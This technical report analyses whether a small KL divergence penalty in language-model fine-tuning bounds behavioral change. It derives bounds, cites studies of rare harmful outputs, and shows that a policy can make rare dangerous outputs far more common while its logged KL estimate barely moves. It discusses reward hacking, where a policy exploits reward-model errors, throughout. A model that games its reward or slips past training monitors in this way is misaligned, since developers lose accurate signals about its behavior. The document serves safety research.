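# Whether a small average KL divergence guarantees small behavioral change

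## What the KL penalty measures and the argument it supports

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It generates a response by drawing one token from these probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for some purpose, such as summarizing articles or answering questions.

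The base model is the model before the round of fine-tuning in question, so it may be a raw text predictor or a model that has already been fine-tuned. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a model on summaries of Reddit posts, then used the result as the base model for the training they were studying. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call each of these models a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

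Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, learned a reward from human judgments. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its responses scored higher. A score like this is a proxy reward U, which equals the true utility V (what the designers want) plus a reward error X. Such errors appeared in these experiments, where the summarizing models ended up copying whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues thought this might partly reflect labelers using copying as a quick check of accuracy.

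If training maximizes the learned reward and nothing else, the policy may come to exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. This is reward hacking: gaining U in ways that do nothing for V, or that harm it. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

expected U − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the fine-tuned policy, π₀ is the base model, KL is a measure of how far apart they are, and β is a number the developers choose. A large β holds the policy near the base model and a small one lets it chase reward. The choice matters quite a lot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were poor with β at 0 and poor again with β at 2, and the best values lay around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes fixed the divergence instead.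 They picked a target and let β drift up when the measured KL was above it and down when it was below, by at most 2 percent per update. A penalty run this way behaves much like a KL budget, a fixed upper limit on the divergence.

### Computing the divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier the response is under P than under Q. KL is the average of its logarithm over responses drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

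Suppose a question about a medicine has just two possible responses, a plain answer and the same answer with advice to see a doctor. The base model gives the plain answer 90 percent of the time and adds the advice 10 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, the split is even. The divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

In the same example, if the reward model scores the advice one point higher than the plain answer and β is 0.455, the even split is the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Lambert (2026) derives the general rule, known as exponential tilting, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It multiplies each response's base probability by exp(U/β), where U is the response's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here the one-point difference multiplies the odds of the advice by exp(1/0.455), or about 9,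 which turns odds of one to nine into even odds.

Multiplying a nonzero probability by an exponential never makes it zero. So if the base model has some chance of producing bad outputs, the optimal penalized policy does too. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes this point about training near convergence.

### Which way the divergence runs

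KL is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions affects what the penalty can prevent. In the table, the base model gives advice on the medicine question 10 percent of the time, while the fine-tuned policy's rate varies.

| Responses with advice after fine-tuning | KL(fine-tuned‖base), the penalty | KL(base‖fine-tuned), the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 nats | infinite |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
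| 50% | 0.511 nats | 0.368 nats |
| 100% | 2.303 nats | infinite |

If a base model gives a piece of advice in 10% of its responses to a prompt, a fine-tuned policy that always gives the advice has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base model, while one that never gives it has a divergence of about 0.1 nats. The second figure is small because the divergence is an average over the fine-tuned policy's own responses. Responses the policy no longer produces drop out of the average, leaving only the slight increase in the probability of the others. In general, removing a set of responses with total probability q under the base model, and scaling up the rest in proportion, gives a divergence of −ln(1 − q). A policy could therefore stop producing responses that made up half of the base model's probability on a prompt with a divergence of 0.69 nats.

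Lambert describes the KL penalty as large when the new model puts substantial probability where the base model puts little. For example, if the base model gives a response one time in a million, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model. The penalty therefore guards fairly well against a policy that constantly does strange new things, but poorly against one that stops giving warnings.

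Even if losing a behavior adds little to the KL penalty, training won't necessarily cause that loss. Lambert also reviews work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on solutions near the original policy anyway. But when they related forgetting to KL divergence, they put the base model first, the order that does register lost behavior.

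### An average taken three times

The KL in a training log is a single number that averages many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives the full objective, which contains three averages. The first is over questions from the training set, the second is over the group of responses the algorithm draws for each question, and the third is over the tokens in each response. Because the third average divides the summed per-token divergence by the response's length, a token in a 100-token response carries ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response.

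Not everyone takes the third average, and leaving it out changes the number enormously. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log density ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Taking expectations gives the chain rule:

KL of the whole response = expected sum, over its tokens, of the per-token KL

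The per-token KL is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at one point in the text. The expectation averages this divergence over texts that the fine-tuned policy generates, so contexts that the policy never reaches do not affect the average.

A KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. For the same pair of models, the fine-tuned policy then assigns its typical token about 1 percent more probability than the base model does, and its typical whole response about 22,000 times as much. A reported "KL of 0.01" is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled per token or per response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, which is a third of a nat per token. Over a 1,000-token response, 8 nats would be 0.008 per token. In this report, "average KL" without further qualification means the whole-response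 figure averaged over the training prompts.

The number is also usually an estimate. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the training program samples some and averages a statistic of them. The simplest statistic is the log ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that its average is the true KL but that its value on an individual token can be negative. In the medicine example, each plain answer contributes −0.588 and each answer with advice contributes 1.609, for an average of 0.511. Other estimators avoid negative values and keep the right average, but none of them can reflect a response missing from the sample.

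### Where the penalty is still in use

Lambert finds a KL term in most training on human preferences as of 2026, but many recipes for reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, have removed it. Lambert's two reasons are that rewards in reasoning training are harder to over-optimize and that longer runs need room to explore. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because its training is meant to bring out behaviors that the base model rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early, and a penalty would discourage them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps the penalty, as does the *DeepSeek-V3.2* objective, where its strength varies by domain and can usefully fall to zero in mathematics.

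Some training recipes use a KL term to copy other models rather than to keep the model close to its base. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a final training stage that minimizes the divergence from more than ten specialist teacher models.

### The argument

The hope behind the penalty is that a policy near the base model stays where the reward model is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy in the range where the reward is valid. Stiennon and colleagues gave a similar reason, that outputs should not become too different from those the reward model had seen in training, and added that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe limiting the damage from reward errors as the penalty's main purpose, on their way to arguing that it can fail at this. Set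 out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Training keeps the average KL small.
2. So the fine-tuned policy's distribution over responses stays close to the base model's.
3. So its behavior stays close to the base model's.
4. So errors in the reward can do little harm.

Whether step 1 holds depends on the training run, and a penalty does not guarantee it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps on long reasoning. Developers can also keep the divergence small without a penalty, for instance by stopping training early. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a second reward model stood in for true utility, and its score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping earlier, although this result may be sensitive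 to the training settings.

Step 2 is mathematical and holds in the sense that a small KL implies exact bounds on some other measures of distance. The move to step 3 is harder to judge because "behavior" could mean several things. Step 4 needs an extra assumption about errors in the reward. Keeping the policy near familiar responses helps only if the reward is roughly right there and no rare response has an error so large that even a small probability of producing it outweighs everything else. Kwa and colleagues discuss such errors under the name "heavy tails".

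As for behavior, someone who says that fine-tuning changed it only a little might have any of four things in mind.

"Small behavioral change" might mean a small change in the probability of some kind of output. For example, if the base model gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 10,000, the fine-tuned policy would do so about as often. An increase from one in 10,000 to one in 100 is less than one percentage point, but it makes these responses 100 times as common. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on how many people use the model and how bad the output is.

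Behavioral change might mean a change in the average of a score, such as a helpfulness rating or the proxy reward itself. This average can change a lot even when the probabilities of responses barely change. For example, a response that occurs once in 1,000 times and scores a million adds 1,000 points to the average. A ceiling on the score limits how much a rare response can raise the average.

"Small behavioral change" might also mean a small change on the worst prompt. An average KL of 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts can occur when every prompt has a divergence of 0.1 nats, or when 999 prompts have none and one has 100 nats, which is large enough to allow a completely different response. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a developer worried about a single catastrophic request.

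Finally, the claim might be about prompts that were never in training, which are nearly all the prompts a deployed model receives. The average KL does not directly measure divergence on these prompts, because it is computed only over training prompts. By definition, a policy fine-tuned only on mathematics questions could have a tiny average KL on them and any amount of divergence on a question about medicine. If the policy does stay close to the base model on the medical question, the reason must be how neural networks generalize from one kind of prompt to another.

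## What a small KL divergence does guarantee

A small average KL divergence on the training prompts limits how much behavior can change on those prompts. These limits are theorems, and they hold regardless of which algorithm produced the fine-tuned policy or how badly its reward was chosen.

The theorems compare one probability distribution with another, but a training run has two distributions for every prompt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, handles this by treating the prompt and response as a single draw. If training picks prompt x with probability ρ(x) and the model gives response y, the pair has probability ρ(x)·π(y|x) under the fine-tuned policy and ρ(x)·π₀(y|x) under the base model. Dividing the first by the second cancels ρ(x) and leaves the density ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). The average of its logarithm over pairs generated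 by the fine-tuned policy is the whole-response KL averaged over prompts.

The average KL is a KL divergence between two distributions over prompt–response pairs, so any theorem about the KL divergence between two distributions applies to it. The conclusions are then about a prompt picked at random from the training distribution.

### A limit on any kind of output

Take some kind of output, such as answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Let q be its probability under the base model and p its probability after fine-tuning. If someone recorded only whether each response was of this kind, the divergence between the two sets of records would be

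kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

According to the data-processing inequality, applying the same rule to draws from two distributions cannot increase the KL between them. Here the rule turns each response into a yes or a no, so

kl(p, q) ≤ KL(π‖π₀)

The chain rule explains why. It splits the full divergence into three parts:

KL(π‖π₀) = kl(p, q) + p · (KL among responses of this kind) + (1 − p) · (KL among all the others)

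The last two parts can't be negative, so kl(p, q) is at most the total. Both are zero when fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every response of this kind by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. The inequality is then an equality, so no tighter limit follows from q and the KL alone.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves a version for many pairs of distributions at once. If there is one pair per prompt, then p, q and the KL become averages over prompts. The kind of output can also be a different set of responses on each prompt. For example, "a wrong answer" can be a different set for each question, since a wrong answer to one may be a right answer to another.

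If q is zero and p is not, p/q is infinite, and so is the KL. A finite average KL therefore guarantees that an output the base model could never produce remains impossible after fine-tuning, at least on the training prompts. This rarely matters in practice, because a language model normally assigns every token some probability, however small. If q is small but not zero, p can still be many times larger.

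The inequality has no neat solution for p, although a computer finds one easily. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a rougher limit that anyone can work out by hand:

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

The formula holds because p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is never below −ln 2. For an output with a base probability of 10 percent and a KL of 0.1 nats, it gives a ceiling of 34 percent, while the exact ceiling is 26 percent.

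The same inequality holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, with the two average scores in place of p and q. To prove this, Gerchinovitz and colleagues turn the score into a yes-or-no question. For each response, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and ask whether it is below the response's score. Across all responses, the probability of a yes equals the average score, so the earlier argument applies.

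### Pinsker's inequality

A simpler and better-known limit does not involve q at all. Pinsker's inequality is

|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence is 0.1 nats, the probability of any kind of output can change by at most about 0.22. This limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, and from there upward the inequality rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

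*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) derives Pinsker's limit on individual probabilities from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two models in the probability of any kind of output. If this distance is 0.22, one could coordinate the models' random draws so that they gave identical responses to the same prompts 78 percent of the time.

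Pinsker's inequality is a loosened form of the event bound kl(p, q) ≤ KL (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). The difference between the two bounds is largest for small probabilities. Each range in the table shows the rates that the event bound permits after fine-tuning.

| Average KL | Pinsker's limit on the shift | Permitted rates if the base rate is 50% | Permitted rates if the base rate is 10% |
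|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 7 points | 43% to 57% | 6% to 14.5% |
| 0.1 nats | 22 points | 28% to 72% | 0.1% to 26% |
| 1 nat | 71 points | 0% to 100% | 0% to 69% |

At a base rate of 50 percent, Pinsker's inequality and the event bound nearly agree for small divergences. At 10 percent, Pinsker's inequality permits a rise of 22 percentage points for a KL of 0.1 nats, but the event bound permits only 16. Under either limit, 0.1 nats allows changes that users would notice. For example, a model that declined half of some class of requests could come to decline nearly three quarters of them. At 0.01 nats, the guarantee is much closer to what people probably mean when they call a policy "close to the base model".

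Total variation distance is still limited when the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) presents alongside Pinsker's, caps the distance at √(1 − exp(−KL)). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is tighter below 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber's is tighter above. But the Bretagnolle–Huber cap is 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10 nats, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to help predict behavior.

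### A limit on average scores

Many scores have no fixed range. Mroueh points out that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number. For these scores, a limit on how much probabilities change does not by itself limit how much the average score changes. That also requires an assumption about how often the base model produces extreme scores.

The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For two distributions P and Q, and any function h of the response for which the averages are finite,

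KL(P‖Q) ≥ (average of h under P) − ln(average of exp(h) under Q)

and some choice of h makes the two sides equal, or as nearly equal as one likes. The inequality has a short proof. Let Q* be the exponential tilting of Q by h. Writing out the logarithms shows that the left side exceeds the right by exactly KL(P‖Q*), which cannot be negative.

Now let Q be the base model, P the fine-tuned policy and r a score with average μ under the base model. Choose h = λ(r − μ), where λ is any positive number. The formula becomes

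λ · (new average − μ) ≤ KL + ln(average of exp(λ(r − μ)) under the base model)

The last term is where the assumption comes in. A score is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if this term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Substituting this and dividing by λ gives

new average − μ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

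The inequality holds for every positive λ, so one may pick the λ that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2·KL)/σ. Repeating the argument with −r in place of r gives the same limit on a fall. The result is

|new average − μ| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

At 0.1 nats the average can move by at most 0.45σ, while at 10 nats it can move by 4.5σ. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve, a policy with a divergence of 10 nats could have an *average* response as good as the best of about 250,000 responses from the base model. The limit is attainable for an exact bell curve, because exponential tilting shifts the whole curve and the KL is half the square of that shift, measured in standard deviations.

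If a score's range has width b, σ is at most b/2. The average of a score between 0 and 1 therefore changes by at most √(KL/2), the same limit that Pinsker's inequality gives.

Mroueh carries out the derivation for one prompt at a time and averages over prompts before choosing λ, so the scale σ has to cover only how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives every answer to an easy question 5 and every answer to a hard question −5, the gap between the two questions does not loosen the limit.

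Scores with somewhat heavier tails than a bell curve still obey a limit. Mroueh gives one for sub-gamma scores, whose extreme values may be as common as those of an exponential distribution. It adds a term proportional to the divergence:

|new average − μ| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL) + c · KL

where c measures how slowly the tail falls. At small divergences the extra term hardly matters. For an exponential distribution, the largest possible shift at 0.1 nats is 0.52 standard deviations, against 0.45 for a bell curve. At 10 nats it is 12.6, against 4.5.

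### Policies trained on a reward

The results so far hold for any fine-tuned policy. In the published version of their paper, Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) apply the limit to policies chosen for their reward. The policy with the highest proxy reward within a KL divergence of Δ nats from the base model has an average reward at most σ√(2Δ) above the base model's, provided the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm could not exceed this bound, since for a given Δ it depends only on the base model's distribution of rewards. Earlier experiments, including those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found that proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, and the theorem accounts for this.

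Mroueh and Nitsure also treat best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The base model generates n responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the KL of this procedure from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers had taken this expression to be the exact value, but the KL can be lower. For example, if the base model always gives the same response to some prompt, picking the best of 16 copies changes nothing and the KL is zero.

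The guarantee requires only an upper bound on the KL. For the best of n = 16 samples, that bound is 1.84 nats, so the average reward can rise by at most 1.92σ. This limit is close to what happens with a normal distribution, where the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean.

These bounds limit how much the proxy reward can rise, but a developer worried about reward errors cares more about how much true utility V can fall. The limit on averages covers this too, because it applies to decreases as well as increases and holds for any score r, including V. If V is sub-Gaussian under the base model with scale σ_V, average true utility can fall by at most σ_V√(2·KL), *whatever* reward the developers trained on. At a KL of 0.1 nats, even a policy trained to minimize V would lose at most 0.45σ_V. This is a good reason to want a small KL.

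For best-of-n, Mroueh relates true reward to proxy reward by assuming that the two never differ by more than ε. Picking the best of 16 responses then raises the average true reward by at most 1.92σ + 1.56ε, where 1.56 is twice the largest possible total variation distance between best-of-16 and the base model (0.78). Selection never lowers the average proxy reward, so by the same reasoning the average true reward can fall by at most 1.56ε. This floor does not guarantee any improvement. Assuming a small ε is also a strong assumption, because the reward model's error must stay within it on every response.

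Kwa and colleagues prove a more general but less precise result in Theorem 2. It applies to any quantity that is light-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. If the KL divergence is bounded, the quantity's average under the new policy is also bounded, and as the KL divergence approaches zero, the average approaches its value under the base model.

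In their proof, they find the distribution that reaches a given average with the lowest KL divergence, which is again an exponential tilting of the base distribution. If the base distribution has a light tail, the average stays finite under a small enough tilt and returns to its original value as the tilt shrinks to zero.

The theorem gives no rate, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether 0.1 nats is small enough for a particular score. The Donsker–Varadhan argument provides a rate. When both tails are light and the KL is small, the largest possible shift is close to √(2·KL) standard deviations, as it is for a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues define heavy tails by large positive values alone, but the lower tail matters too. A light upper tail limits how far an average can rise, but guaranteeing that true utility will not fall also requires very bad responses to be suitably rare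 under the base model.

The paper applies Theorem 2 to true utility. In its main result, the proxy reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, and light-tailed true utility ends up no higher than under the base model. If the lower tail is also light, the same theorem implies that true utility ends up no lower either, so the developers keep roughly the utility they had but don't get the improvement they trained for.

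### Conditions on the guarantee

None of these theorems limits behavior on prompts outside the training set, because the average KL does not cover them.

Even on the training prompts, a small average KL allows a large divergence on a few prompts, but not on many. The KL on a prompt is never negative, so if the average is 0.1 nats, at most a tenth of the prompts can reach 1 nat, and at most one in 100 can reach 10 nats.

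The limits on unbounded scores also need light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe tails with a number θ, where the probability of a value beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. A bell curve has θ = 2 and an exponential distribution has θ = 1. When θ is below 1, the average of exp(λ(r − μ)) may be infinite for every positive λ, in which case the Donsker–Varadhan argument gives no finite limit on the shift. The limits on probabilities and on bounded scores still hold, because they need no assumption about tails.

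Finally, the KL has to be small for the whole response. At 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the shift in any next-token probability to about 0.07 on average over the positions in a response. But the total reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, and at that point the inequality no longer rules out any change in the probabilities of whole responses. Ziegler and colleagues went well past this point in one experiment, where they set a target of 8 nats. A KL that large allows the average of a sub-Gaussian score to move by up to 4σ.

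KL divergence also adds up over independent responses, so an average of 0.01 nats per response becomes 1 nat over a batch of 100 independent prompts and responses. Pinsker's limit on the change in an event's probability rises from 7 percentage points for an event in one response, such as giving dangerous advice, to 71 points for an event that depends on the whole batch, such as giving dangerous advice at least once.

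## How cheaply rare outputs can become common

Many worries about language models concern outputs the base model almost never produces, such as working instructions for a weapon. The event bound, kl(p, q) ≤ KL, limits how common such an output can become after fine-tuning. Each entry in the table is the highest probability p the bound permits.

| Probability under the base model | KL of 0.1 nats | KL of 1 nat | KL of 10 nats |
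|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

At 0.1 nats, these limits are far below the roughly 22 percent that Pinsker's inequality allows, but they still let rare outputs become much more common. Going from one in a million to 1.2 percent multiplies the probability by about 12,000, and going from one in a billion to 0.7 percent multiplies it by nearly seven million.

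*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each, so it averages one harmful output a day. If further fine-tuning produced a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from that model, all of it from making harmful outputs more likely, the new model could produce about 12,000 a day.

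### Why rarity adds so little to the cost

Consider a policy that copies the base model except for a share α of its responses, which it replaces with one particular response. If that response has probability q under the base model, its new probability is p = α + (1 − α)q. Kwa and colleagues give the exact divergence of this mixture:

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − α)(1 − q) · ln(1 − α)

When α is small but much larger than q, this is approximately

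KL ≈ α · ln(α/q)

The approximation is too high by about α. When the policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, the approximation gives 0.092 nats, while the exact figure is 0.082.

The same formula holds for a set of responses with total probability q, provided the policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the base model.

The KL divergence depends on an output's rarity only through a logarithm. Making an output 1,000 times rarer under the base model adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to its log density ratio, and this increase is weighted by α, the share of the policy's responses that give the output. At a share of 1 percent, the divergence rises by 0.069 nats. Raising an output's probability to 1 percent produces a divergence of 0.08 nats if its base probability was one in a million, 0.15 if it was one in a billion and 0.22 if it was one in a trillion.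 The other 99 percent of responses add almost nothing, because each has become only 1 percent less likely.

The table shows what a given KL permits, but a training run may never come close to those limits. Reinforcement learning usually has to sample an output before it can reward it. A run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 90 percent chance of never producing a particular one-in-a-million output, although rewarding similar responses could still make that output more likely.

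*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens once such outputs appear. It considers training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response, and it defines a hack as an incorrect response that the checker accepts. In its model, two forces change the hacks' share of accepted responses. One is proportional to that share, so it gives rare hacks a weak push that strengthens as they become more common. The other can work for or against them. The model leaves out sampling noise, so it does not describe how training finds the first hack.

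Training that aims at a rare output from the start can make it common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, to make chosen events more likely, some as rare as one in a billion. They did this to measure how rare the events were in the original models. For events in GPT-2 rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from the adjusted model were enough for a rough estimate. So neural networks can at least represent policies that make rare outputs common, and gradient-based training can find them when it has a suitable signal.

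### An output too improbable to matter

One reply is that extremely improbable outputs stay rare because even the logarithm of their rarity is very large. For example, Kwa and colleagues used an optimizer to find a string of tokens that a reward model scored highly, then calculated the KL divergence of a policy that output this string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat.

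The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was −1,339.70, which is a probability of about one in 10^582. The divergence is

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 · 1,335.10 = 13.35 nats

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, which would give a negative number, but its answer of 13.35 is right. The paper also prints a subtraction in the reward calculation, but the reported gain of 0.0257 over the base model's average reward comes from addition, 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329).

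This is a very inefficient use of KL divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, the policy could always give responses that rank in the top 1/630,000 of the base model's responses by reward. A KL penalty of any reasonable strength would therefore discourage the policy from producing this string 1 percent of the time.

Still, "rare" here means rarer than 1 percent. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the policy could give the string about 75 times in a million responses. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the string does. A meaningless sequence that scores well under a reward model would only confuse the people who saw it, but a command that deletes a company's database could do serious harm.

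### One string or a kind of behavior

A more serious weakness of the reply is that people usually care about a kind of behavior, such as giving dangerous instructions or inventing a citation, rather than one exact string. A vast number of strings can exhibit the same behavior. The base probability of the behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all these strings, and this sum can be large even when each probability is tiny.

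For example, if each token in a 300-token answer has a probability of about 37 percent, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10^130. Yet the model produces some answer every time. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ran into the same problem when they measured how likely models were to reveal how to make dangerous substances. Most of their experiments used the probability of one specific sentence, because computing it takes only a single pass through the model. But this measure misses sentences that give the same instruction in a different word order, which would be just as useful to an attacker. So in a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance.

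Angell and colleagues measured a broad kind of behavior, answering harmfully, in five models that developers had already fine-tuned for safety. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past its safeguards. When the researchers took the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer on 74 percent. The corresponding figures were 1.0 and 27.1 percent for Phi-4, and 0.3 and 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

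Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer on 63 percent of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that mistakes were less common than that, unless Olmo's answers were unusually easy to classify.

If the estimates are roughly right, harmful answers to many of these requests have base probabilities of around one in 10,000 or higher. Raising a behavior's probability from one in 10,000 to 1 percent requires a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats, about 370 times less than raising Kwa and colleagues' string to 1 percent.

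Rewording a request can also make a rare output much more common. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning and adding no tricks to get past the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. If users used all 26 wordings equally often, the average chance would be at least 0.7 percent, so the estimate for the original wording would badly understate how common the behavior was.

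Some behaviors have only one acceptable form. For example, a model asked for a password it has never seen cannot succeed by rephrasing its answer. Even then, the KL divergence required depends on the output's length. Raising the probability of a particular 20-digit number from one in 10^20 to 1 percent would require 0.40 nats. An output must be both long and exact to require as much divergence as the optimized string, and most of the behaviors that developers worry about are neither.

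### Why the change is hard to see in a sample

When a rare output becomes common, the KL estimate in the training log may or may not rise, depending on the share of responses affected. If an output goes from one in a million responses to 1.2 percent, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 12 examples, which is enough to notice.

Now suppose that the policy produces a new output only once in 10,000 responses, with a log density ratio of 1,000. The output adds 0.1 nats to the true KL, because 1,000/10,000 is 0.1. But a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, and the estimated KL is then approximately zero if nothing else has changed. If the output appears once in the sample, the estimate jumps to about 1 nat, ten times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but almost no individual sample gives an estimate close to the true value.

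Collecting more responses helps, but a developer needs about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the output at least once. Pooling responses from many training steps averages over different policies, because the policy keeps changing. An occasional spike is also easy to mistake for noise.

Less extreme cases can be even harder to detect. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000 makes it 100,000 times as common, but requires a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats. A typical training log would not show a change that small, even if the KL estimate were perfect.

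The log ratio is not the only statistic that developers average to estimate KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* lists it with two others, where r is the density ratio of a sampled response or token:

- k1 = ln r, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT
- k2 = ½ · (ln r)²
- k3 = 1/r − 1 + ln r, which DeepSeek used for its DeepSeekMath model

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that k2 and k3 have smaller average squared errors than k1 when there are few samples. But in the example above, if a sample of 1,000 whole responses misses the rare output, k2 and k3 both give an estimate of about 0.000000005 nats. If the sample contains it once, k3 gives about 1 nat and k2 gives about 500. Taking more samples doesn't correct k2, because its long-run average is 50 nats. It is accurate only when log ratios are small.

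Rounding can introduce another error. When two distributions are nearly equal, a computer may round a small log ratio to exactly zero. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) shows that k2 and its gradients then become zero too.

### Using the full next-token distribution

The k1 estimate uses only the sampled token's probability, even though the model has already computed the whole next-token distribution. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use the whole distribution to get a better estimate with little extra computation. They sample a response as usual, calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and add up the results. This estimate is never negative, is correct on average, and never has higher variance than k1.

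They tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 sampled responses to each. The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the full-distribution method. k3 did worst, with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. It did badly because of negative reviews, which were likely under the base model but very unlikely after fine-tuning. When one appeared in a sample, 1/r was enormous.

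This result is compatible with the finding that k3 has smaller errors than k1 in small samples, because k3's performance depends on how the two models differ. It does well when their probabilities are similar everywhere, but it can do very badly when fine-tuning has made some responses much rarer.

The full-distribution method also improved training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, and their method produced 76 percent of the models with the best combinations of high reward and low KL.

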